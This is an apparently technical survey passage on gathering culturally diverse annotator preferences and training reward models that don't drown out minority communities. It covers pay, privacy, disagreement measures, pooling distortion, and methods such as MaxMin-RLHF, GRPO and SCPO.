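Projects differ on whether to pay annotators the same rate for the same work in every country. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM participants £9 an hour regardless of country, for a total of about £14,850. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, researchers followed their institution's consultant rates, which varied by country and seniority.

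A uniform rate treats people equally, but it buys more in some countries than in others. £9 may attract a graduate in one country and only people between jobs in another, so the samples may differ for reasons unrelated to culture. Rates tied to local wages partly avoid this problem, but they pay a Kenyan less than an American for equally expert knowledge of their own country. Developers who compare countries should at least report the rate in each, so that others can judge who was likely to accept it.

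Wages are only part of the problem. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) links low pay among crowdworkers in poorer countries to their foreign status and to a lack of training and inclusion in their online jobs. It also describes a Nairobi study of people connected with Sama, a data-work platform, in which those who received training and a place in the hiring pool had lower unemployment and higher monthly earnings than those who received only training. Steady data work can therefore benefit people.

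Steady work would probably improve the data too. Workers whose next payment depends on an anonymous client's approval have good reason to guess which answer the client wants. Tighter monitoring could make this worse. *The Consensus Trap* criticises experiments that track annotators' faces and brainwaves for shifting scrutiny from the work to the worker's state of mind. Guaranteed pay for completed hours and a way to question the guidelines would address the incentive to guess more directly.

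### Privacy when judgments carry an identity

To check whether subgroups disagree, developers have to record who made each judgment, but these records can make annotators identifiable. PRISM's public data link conversations about abortion, religion and workplace disputes to numbered profiles. Kirk and colleagues searched the texts for phone numbers and email addresses, gave participants 14 days to withdraw, and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but they warn that identification is still possible. Iceland had a single participant in the study, whom an acquaintance might recognise from an age group, a religion and a few sentences of self-description.

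In small communities, it is harder to describe annotators without revealing who they are. *GENDIS* had three annotators per country, so it described each country's team as a whole and left out sensitive details. This protected the annotators, but the panels were also too small to show whether disagreements were related to age, gender or profession.

Removing names does not fully protect privacy, because a trained model can also reveal information about its training data. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, fine-tuned a model on average World Values Survey answers from different regions. An attacker with access to the model's parameters could often tell which region a record came from. The risk is greater for groups than for individuals, and it is partly unavoidable, since a model that reflects a region's values well must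 contain information about those values.

Qi and colleagues tested several forms of differential privacy, which limits how much any one label can affect the trained model. The simplest, randomised response, sometimes replaces the true label with a random alternative. For a label with *K* possible values, the software keeps the true one with probability

$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon} + K - 1}$$

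where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a choice between two answers with ε at 1, the software would keep the annotator's real choice 73% of the time and reverse it otherwise. Developers know the reversal rate and can correct the community's average for it, but they would need about 4.7 times as many judgments for the same precision. In the basic budget, $210,000 would become almost $1 million. With ε at 3, they would need only about 22% more.

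Qi and colleagues found that randomised response performed almost as well as ordinary training once ε was large. But at ε = 9 it would change fewer than one of their 1,500 training labels on average, so the good results come with almost no added protection. The privacy guarantee also weakens with every label a person gives, because the values of ε add up. Someone who made 67 comparisons at ε = 3 would have a total of 201, which is no meaningful guarantee. Reversing some choices also does not hide the profiles and written explanations, which identify people far more directly.

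## Measuring and recording disagreement between annotators

Keeping a profile of each annotator is worth the privacy risk only if it helps developers find out why annotators disagree. Suppose two members of one community rate response B, the indirect refusal to the cousin, on a scale from 1 to 5, and one gives it a 2 while the other gives it a 4. One may have misread it. They may have understood the instructions differently, with one rating the politeness of the advice and the other rating whether it would stop the requests. They may like B equally well, but one rarely gives more than a 3. Or they may really disagree about how relatives should treat each other. Only this last kind of disagreement belongs in a cultural reward signal, but developers can't identify it from the two scores alone.

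### Telling the causes apart

Each cause calls for a different test, and every test needs more than one rating of the same answer.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ask the same person again a few weeks later | Her second rating differs from her first |
| Unclear instructions | Give half the annotators a fuller definition | The two halves rate differently |
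| Scale use | Ask people to rank the answers as well | The ratings differ but the rankings match |
| Values | Have several people from each community rate the same answers | The communities rank the answers differently, and do so again with new people |

A simple model shows why a single rating is not enough. Write the rating that person *j* from community *g* gives to answer *i* as

$$y_{ij} = q_i + c_{ig} + v_{ij} + s_j + e_{ij}$$

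where *q* is the answer's general quality, *c* is an adjustment that her community shares, *v* is her own departure from her community's view, *s* is her habit of rating high or low, and *e* is error. If only one person rates each answer, developers have one number and five unknowns. Further ratings from the same community average out *v* and *e*, and a second rating from the same person helps to separate the two.

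With PRISM's single annotator per prompt, researchers can estimate *s* from each person's many ratings, but they can't separate *c* from *v*.

### Why the CARE annotators agreed so well

Krippendorff's alpha compares two quantities:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D_o* is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and *D_e* is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset. For numerical ratings, disagreement usually means the squared difference. In a large dataset, alpha is then roughly the variance between answers divided by the total variance, so it depends on the answers as much as on the annotators. Suppose annotators' ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the answers' average ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, alpha is 0.86. If the answers are more alike and their averages have a standard deviation of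 only 0.75 points, alpha is 0.36 for the same annotators.

CARE's alphas of 0.84 to 0.92 come from answers that varied widely in quality. In Japanese, GPT-4o averaged 8.3 out of 10 on questions about the whole country, while Mistral-7B averaged 2.3 on the test questions before preference training. Almost any careful reader would rank GPT-4o above Mistral-7B.

The rating rules made agreement even easier. Guo and colleagues told annotators to rely on a reference answer and to consider accuracy, relevance and detail. Annotators had to score any answer with wrong information below 6, and give correct answers higher scores for more useful detail. Two people who disagree about family duty could follow these rules and give the same ratings. The annotators were also similar to each other, since all of them had lived abroad.

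Many of the questions also have a factual core, which raises agreement. Correlations between annotators were 0.97 to 0.99 for literacy and 0.88 to 0.90 for opinions. The pattern has exceptions, since the Chinese annotators agreed less about entities (0.84) than about social norms (0.96). Even the correlations for opinions are high, so the rating rules and the differences in quality between responses probably matter more than the factual content. To learn how much native speakers agree about cultural fit, developers would have to drop the reference answer and use candidate responses of similar quality.

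High agreement can mean that annotators were asked a narrow question or that they were alike. For *Global MMLU* (2024), a multilingual version of a widely used exam benchmark, at least three annotators judged whether each sampled question needed cultural knowledge and whether its answer would change over time. They disagreed on both judgments for the subject "moral scenarios", but were unanimous about change over time in 12 subjects. Agreement about change over time can be easy to reach because some answers, such as the solution to an algebra problem, clearly stay the same.

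Agreement also depends on the material being annotated. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), annotators judged the relevance and viewpoint of texts about territorial claims. Among the Chinese annotators, alpha for viewpoint was 0.83 on Chinese texts and 0.44 on English ones. The paper attributes the low figures to the difficulty of working across languages, but the Korean annotators agreed with each other slightly more on English texts (0.65) than on Korean ones (0.54).

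### How often people disagree about the same answer

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how disagreement affects training. Its 1,095 participants, recruited through Prolific in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, with an average of 3.1 raters per pair.

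All the prompts concerned gender, and all the answers came from one model with 7 billion parameters and no safety filtering. The extended version, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), adds that some answers followed instructions such as to respond as someone who believes in patriarchy. This gave raters plenty to object to, but ordinary cultural advice rarely resembles these answers.

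Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but Ali and colleagues counted any difference on the five-point scale, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree". The figure could therefore reflect small slips as well as conflicting values. If everyone held the same opinion but marked the matching point only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked one of the two neighbouring points, three raters would differ in 77% of cases and four raters in 87%.

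The alphas, which measure agreement within each group, are more informative. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.35 among white and 0.44 among Black participants, and 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Restricting the panel to one gender, ethnicity or political group clearly did not produce consensus, so a developer cannot treat one woman's rating as the female view. The alphas would probably be higher if the answers came from several models of unequal quality, as in CARE, so the gap between the two studies does not measure how much more people disagree about gender than about culture.

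### What the group differences amount to

Ali and colleagues fitted a regression that estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. They report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, so the differences in the share of people who agree are smaller. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, the estimate implies that about 35% of men would. If 40% of white participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 49% of Black participants would.

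Country made no significant difference on any of the five dimensions, according to the tables in the extended version. This result matters most for a cultural signal, although Germany and the United States are not the hardest test. It also does not show that Germans and Americans judged the answers alike, because the regression estimated one average shift per country. If Germans rated frank answers higher and gentle ones lower than Americans did, the two differences could cancel out.

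Ali and colleagues tested whether group differences reach a trained model by using DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. These effects are small but statistically significant, so a model can pick up a group's tendencies even when members of the group often disagree.

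### What developers lose when they combine ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in five ways. The table gives the change in toxicity relative to a model without this training.

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept separately | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
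| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between annotators is informative and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

Averaging also hides who disagreed, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests a simpler explanation for why majority vote did little better than using a single rater. With three raters and five options, there is often no majority. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 4, majority vote picks one at random, whereas the average rounds to 2. Requiring unanimity has a different drawback, since it leaves only about 15% of the answers to train on.

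Averaging three people's ratings may also correct for generous and strict raters. Each participant rated five answers drawn at random from more than 1,700, so in most preference pairs, different people probably rated the chosen and rejected answers. Without averaging, an answer could win because it happened to get a lenient rater.

The advice to keep disputed items and not reduce ratings to a majority label is sound for a project that can afford several annotators. Following it may not make the trained model represent minority views, and toxicity scores can't settle whether it does. Nearly everyone wants less abuse, so a method that reduces it more looks better. People don't agree in this way about the cousin's loan, and a method could perfectly preserve a community's split over it without lowering toxicity.

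The scores are also uncertain. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini on 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time on average. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 75% to 95%.

The same limits apply to the comparison of rating scales. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198, so the reduction was about 22% larger with five-point ratings than with binary ones. But annotators used only the five-point scale. Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by merging its points, and for the binary version they also dropped every neutral rating. The experiment therefore shows how much is lost by discarding detail that annotators have already given. It doesn't show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question, or whether five-point ratings are better than asking people to choose between two answers.

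### Separating communities from individuals

With three raters per answer, developers can study average patterns but learn little about any particular answer. If 30% of a population would call an answer unsafe, about a third of three-person panels would unanimously call it safe, and 22% would have a majority calling it unsafe. Two Google-led datasets from 2023 and 2024 addressed this problem in different ways.

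*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents DICES, a resource for studying varied views of safety. For this dataset, 123 Americans rated the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for faults such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 ratings per conversation are enough to estimate a 30% share with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Because everyone rated every conversation, differences between groups cannot come from which conversations they saw.

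A larger part of DICES covers 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from people in the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, reuses this part. In one example, a chatbot tells a user who says he is fine, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to say whether this was unsafe for any reason. Some people may find the remark considerate and others may find it dismissive, and only a large panel can show how common each reading is.

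DICES also shows that the choice of agreement measure can change the conclusion. Latino raters agreed with one another more than other ethnic groups did according to a reliability coefficient, but white raters agreed most when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular label. The results differ possibly because a group that calls almost everything safe will have a large majority on most items, whereas reliability coefficients usually discount agreement expected by chance.

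For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate the offensiveness of English social media comments. At least three people from each region rated each of the 4,554 comments. If 30% of people in one region and 50% in another would find a comment offensive, then with only three raters per region, the estimated gap would have a standard error of about 39 percentage points, too large to be useful for a single comment. Regional tendencies can still show up across thousands of comments.

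Participants also completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns, including care, authority and purity, so Davani and colleagues could group people by moral outlook as well as by region and compare the two groupings. They report substantial regional variation, shaped by individual moral values. They also point to later work on DICES that uses multilevel models. These models estimate group and individual differences together, which separates *c* from *v* in the earlier formula.

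The overall level of disagreement in D3CODE is weak evidence of how much people disagree about everyday language, because half the comments were chosen to provoke disagreement. Participants also had to read English fluently, and they rated offence, which is only a small part of whether advice fits a culture.

### Different judgments or different uses of the scale

Even a reliable difference between countries may come from how people use the rating scale. Suppose three communities rate the two responses to the loan prompt as follows.

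| Community | Response A (frank) | Response B (indirect) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 5 |
| East | 2 | 3 |
| South | 5 | 4 |

North and East both prefer B, and only South prefers A, so a policy trained on preference pairs from each community should treat North and East the same. By average rating, though, North and South look alike at 4.5, and East looks much harsher at 2.5.

D3CODE contains signs of such differences in response habits. Participants could choose "I do not understand this message", and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. The comments were in English, so language ability probably doesn't explain the higher rates in North America and Oceania. Participants there may have noticed missing context more often, or people elsewhere may have been less willing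 to admit confusion. Davani and colleagues removed these responses before their other analyses, so they may have excluded admissions of confusion from some regions while keeping guesses from others.

The moral questionnaire raises a similar doubt. People in one cluster agreed most strongly with all six concerns, including both equal outcomes and rewards according to merit. Some people do value both, but others may tend to agree with any statement they are given.

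Ali and colleagues' data allow a partial check for the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, because participants rated answers on both favourable and unfavourable dimensions. People with this habit should rate answers as both more emotionally aware and more toxic. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness and sensitivity than liberal and white participants respectively, but their toxicity ratings did not differ significantly. Their helpfulness ratings did not differ either, which also suggests that they were not simply more generous raters. The difference therefore looks more like a real judgment about emotional tone, although these groups could have understood the term "emotional awareness" differently.

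D3CODE's design includes a test of whether regional gaps in ratings come from different understandings of "extremely offensive". Half the participants saw a definition of the term, and half used their own. If a regional gap is smaller among those who saw the definition, part of it came from the wording. A gap that stays the same would be better evidence of a difference in judgment, though people can also interpret a definition differently.

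When an annotator compares two answers, her general leniency cancels out because *s* is the same for both. But her choice doesn't show how strong her preference is, so choosing B looks the same whether she finds A slightly stiff or deeply insulting. Developers can record both the preference and its strength by asking her to choose an answer and then rate each one. If they also have everyone rate the same few answers, ranging from plainly rude to plainly considerate, they can see how each community uses the scale before they interpret its other ratings.

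## Training a reward model when communities disagree

The loss for a standard reward model uses only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, so even careful records of who chose which answer do not affect training. Two communities with opposite preferences are therefore treated as a single, somewhat undecided population.

### What pooling does to the smaller community

Suppose annotators compare two answers to the loan prompt. Answer 1 is a frank refusal and answer 2 an indirect one. Community A supplies 60% of the annotators, and its members choose answer 1 with probability 0.9. Community B supplies the other 40%, and its members choose answer 1 with probability 0.2. In the pooled data, the probability that answer 1 wins is

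$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap of log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, in favour of answer 1. If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces answer 1 about 134 times as often as answer 2. Members of B, who prefer answer 2 by four to one, will therefore almost never see it.

| Annotators | Probability that answer 1 wins | Reward gap | Optimal policy at β = 0.1 |
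|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion to 1 for answer 1 |
| B only | 0.20 | −1.39 | 1 million to 1 for answer 2 |
| 60% A, 40% B | 0.62 | 0.49 | 134 to 1 for answer 1 |
| 40% A, 60% B | 0.48 | −0.08 | 2.2 to 1 for answer 2 |

A community's influence depends on how united its members are and on its share of the annotations, which may reflect only where recruitment was easy. A is more united than B, so answer 1 wins whenever A supplies more than 43% of the annotators. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions only makes the estimate of 0.62 more precise.

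Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *MaxMin-RLHF*. A reward model trained on pooled data learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the feedback. The minimum loss to a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share shrinks. In their demonstration with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews, the minority wanted short ones, and each group hardly cared about what the other wanted. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored length, although a short, positive review would have suited both groups. Pooling can therefore lose a preference that nobody opposes.

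### A vote that misses strength of feeling

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". An annotator's community is one example. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

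$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

where *m* is the number of possible answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

Borda counts don't directly account for how much people care. Suppose that, compared with answer 2, answer 1 makes 70% of people better off by 1 unit and the other 30% worse off by 10. On average, answer 1 leaves people 2.3 units worse off. But if everyone chooses the answer that suits them better, answer 1 wins 70% of comparisons, and with β at 0.1 the policy favours it by about 4,800 to 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If the chatbot leaves the grants out, most users save a few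 seconds, but a poorer student could miss out on a place at college.

How consistently annotators choose an answer gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. If each person's choices instead follow a Bradley–Terry model, those who gain 1 unit from answer 1 choose it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never do. Answer 1 then wins just 51% of comparisons, which is still a majority. Raising the loss from 10 to 100 would change almost nothing, because people who lose 10 already reject answer 1 nearly every time.

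The ranking also depends on which other answers annotators see. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer 1, a frank refusal, to answer 2, an indirect one. Developers then add answer 3, a clumsy indirect refusal. The 60% rank the answers 1, 2, 3. The other 40% prefer any indirect refusal to a frank one, so they rank them 2, 3, 1. Answer 1 still wins 60% of its comparisons, but adding answer 3 puts answer 2 ahead with 70%, because everyone prefers answer 2 to answer 3.

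Annotators who understood this could change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked answer 3 above answer 2, answer 2 would win only 40% of its comparisons, and answer 1 would come first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts are known to be vulnerable to this kind of misreporting.

Pooling can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Careless clicking may come close to meeting this condition, but a cultural difference does not, because it raises some answers and lowers others. In general, no method can recover average utility from comparisons affected by hidden context, even with unlimited data. Average utility is also not always the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people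 with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a voting rule gives those people less power.

### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They define distortion as the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the trained policy, in the worst case. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model with a consistency parameter κ. (They call it β, which here stands for the KL penalty.) A higher κ means that people more reliably choose the answer they like better. If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

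$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

The bound is 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.5 for κ = 5 and 5.0 for κ = 10. It rises as people choose more consistently, because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak ones. With κ at 5, suppose 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average, two and a half times the 0.08 average for each of the others, but every answer wins about half its comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore can't identify the special answer as better.

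Standard RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees. For large κ their distortion can be about twice the bound, and with a limit on KL divergence it can grow exponentially in κ. The exponential growth occurs when annotators mostly compare answers that the policy would rarely generate. The reward model then fits those comparisons and may misrank the answers the policy chooses between. CARE's preference pairs have a similar mismatch, though nothing suggests that its losses are close to the worst case. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference policy.

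Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound. It searches for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than fitting a reward. This protects the average user but does not help community B. Answer 1 wins 62% of comparisons with answer 2, so without a KL limit the learned policy would give answer 1 every time. To serve both communities, the policy must be able to give them different answers.

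### Separate models and community labels

The most direct remedy is to train one reward model per community. In the example, A's model learns a gap of 2.20 and B's a gap of −1.39, and each matches its own annotators. However, each model also has to learn the preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as that an answer should address the question, from its own small dataset. Dividing 30,000 comparisons equally among ten communities leaves 3,000 for each, so the random error in each community's estimates is about three times as large as it would be with the pooled data.

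When the data doesn't record who belongs to which community, Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups with expectation–maximisation. This method alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each person's choices and refitting the models to those assignments. It needs several choices per person, since one anonymous choice for the frank refusal could come from a typical member of A or an unusual member of B. The groups it finds may not be cultures. In Community Alignment, for example, the largest split might be between people who like long answers and people who like short ones.

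A reward model conditioned on community needs less data than separate models for each community because it is a single model that takes a community label as an extra input. It computes *r(x, g, y)*, where *g* is the label, and can learn that answer 1 wins 90% of comparisons in community A and 20% in community B while sharing what it learns about everything else. The label can go into the prompt, as in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), either as a number or as a description in words. A description lets the model draw on what it already associates with, say, Lebanon, which helps when data are scarce but may also introduce stereotypes that no annotator expressed.

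People also belong to several communities at once. A user may be Indian, Catholic and under thirty, and ten such yes-or-no categories produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with very few people in them. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes a user's memberships as input, with a guarantee for every listed group even when the groups overlap. For each group, the bound on distortion approaches the best bound Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. The data required grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If that group makes up 2% of the population, the dataset must therefore be 25 times as large as if it made up half.

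Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. Each person supplied one simulated comparison. The method gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning on everyone's pooled preferences. Choosing among the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the pooled training left that group worse off than no training. The experiment shows with real human tastes that raising the average can harm a subgroup. But choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing advice, and the researchers picked the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings.

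### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues keep one policy for everybody and train it to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

They report better results than earlier methods on GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model. *MPO* (2025) objects that balancing competing goals makes training unstable, and that using several reward models followed by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. It proposes a way to combine preferences that needs less computation.

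The objective also requires reward scores that are comparable between groups, and Bradley–Terry scores are not. Let *p* be the probability that the policy gives answer 1, and ignore the KL penalty. If each community's less-liked answer scores 0, A's average reward is 2.20*p* and B's is 1.39(1 − *p*), so the lower of the two is highest when *p* is 0.39. If each community's two scores are instead centred on 0, the best *p* is 0.5. Both versions fit the preference pairs equally well, so how often users get a frank answer depends on an arbitrary choice of where to set zero.

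Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing losses instead of rewards. Their method abbreviates to GRPO but has no connection with Group Relative Policy Optimization. It minimises the DPO loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{g}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

At each step, the algorithm draws a preference pair from one group's data and increases that group's weight according to its loss on the pair. It then rescales all the weights to sum to one and updates the policy, with larger steps for groups with larger weights. Because large groups supply more pairs, the algorithm also corrects for group size to keep them from dominating. Ramesh and colleagues report that the method improved results for the worst-served groups on global opinion data and reduced the differences in loss between groups.

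In the two-community example, the policy can learn both communities' preferences if it is given the community label. Without the label, the worst-group loss is lowest when the implied probability of preferring answer 1 is exactly 0.5. This is also the probability before training, so training would not change the policy.

Even then, a high loss does not always mean that a group is badly served. If a community splits 60 to 40, its average loss can't fall below 0.67, however well the policy represents it, whereas the minimum for community A is 0.33. The algorithm would keep giving weight to the divided community, or to one with careless annotators, even after the policy had learned all it could from that community's data. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they also explore a compromise between worst-case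 and average performance.

### Predicting a range of scores

Developers who don't know the annotators' communities can still try to detect that something is dividing them. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that answer *a* beats answer *b* is

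$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. A wide distribution suggests that people's judgments of an answer depend on something the model can't see.

They tested both versions on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. The model had detected the conflict even though its training data did not include the two sets of instructions.

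They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of the mean, which penalises answers that anyone might strongly reject. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. Using the bottom 1% reduced this to 20.3% or 13.4%, depending on the version. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.4% and 66.2% for the two versions.

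For cultural data, predicted distributions are more useful as a warning than as a reward. They could show developers which prompts need more annotators or separate results for each community. But a wide distribution for the frank refusal does not show who dislikes it. A cautious score would also favour answers that nobody minds, such as telling the user to think it over, which could leave both communities with poor advice. The spread can also be hard to estimate. If answer 1 wins 62% of its comparisons with answer 2, their average scores could be close with little disagreement or far apart with a lot of disagreement, and only comparisons with other answers can show which is true.

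### Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes SCPO, a method for adapting an existing general-purpose reward model to one country at a time. The general-purpose model, called the global model, is both the starting point for training and a stand-in for mainstream preferences.

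SCPO first filters the country's preference pairs. For each pair, the global model's scores imply a probability *p* that the answer the annotator chose should win. SCPO keeps the pair only if *p* is below a threshold, at first 0.5 and later 0.7. The idea is to drop the preferences that the global model already has. SCPO then gives each remaining pair the weight

$$W = \min\!\left(\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T},\, 1\right)$$

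where *T* is a setting close to 1 in the main runs. Training multiplies the usual Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by *W*.

The filter keeps disagreements with the global model, but the weights reduce the influence of the strongest ones. With *T* at 1, a pair with *p* at 0.4 has a weight of 0.67, and one with *p* at 0.01 has a weight of 0.01. Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while an extreme one may be an annotation error or a harmful view. The same rule would also give little weight to a custom that a community holds firmly and the global model strongly rejects, which is what a cultural reward signal most needs to capture.

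Oh and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM's ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and Britain, which they treated as the majority, and countries with too few participants. Within each country, they used 85% of participants for training and the rest for testing. Training started from a small reward model by OpenAssistant. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ordered correctly.

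| Country | Global model | Trained on all the country's pairs | SCPO | SCPO, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 59.9 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 64.2 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.9 | 62.3 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 67.7 | 63.4 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.8 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 |
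| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 7 points" comes from Mexico. Mexico's scores are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs, which would make the gain about eight pairs. In the other six countries, SCPO with its original settings was 0.4 points worse on average than ordinary training. Tuning raised the average gain to 1.3 points, but Oh and colleagues describe only a training and a test split, so they may have chosen the settings on the test data. When they started from the larger and more recent Tülu 3 reward model, ordinary training scored 62.9 and SCPO 61.4, or 61.8 when tuned. Weighting without the filter scored 63.0, no real improvement over ordinary training.

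The filter did select useful pairs when training started from the OpenAssistant model. With 58% of the pairs retained and the same weighting, training on the filter's pairs gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for randomly chosen pairs. But useful pairs are not necessarily culturally distinctive. In one retained example, a Canadian asks whether it is too late in life to learn Japanese. The global model strongly preferred a reply written as if by a 58-year-old who had always wanted to learn a language, while the annotator preferred one that addressed the question. The filter had found one of the global model's many mistakes, as that model ordered only 59% of the test pairs correctly.

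Oh and colleagues also call SCPO up to 280% more data-efficient. This figure appears to refer to Tülu 3, where the filter kept about a third of the pairs and SCPO did slightly worse than training on all of them. The filter reduces computing but not labelling, because annotators must label every pair before it can run.

Oh and colleagues also tested SCPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with each country's distribution of answers. The reward model scored every answer option, and they measured how closely its scores matched that distribution, with 100 as a perfect match. SCPO raised the match from about 83 to 92 or 93 in Chile, Mexico and Canada, and left Australia's at 82. The gains are large, but the test covered only four countries. South Africa had no survey data, and they left out New Zealand and Israel because SCPO had done worse there on PRISM. They also compared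 SCPO with the global model and an earlier method, not with ordinary training on the country's pairs, so the filter and weights may have contributed little. Scoring the Chilean model against Canadian answers would show whether it had learned anything specific to Chile.

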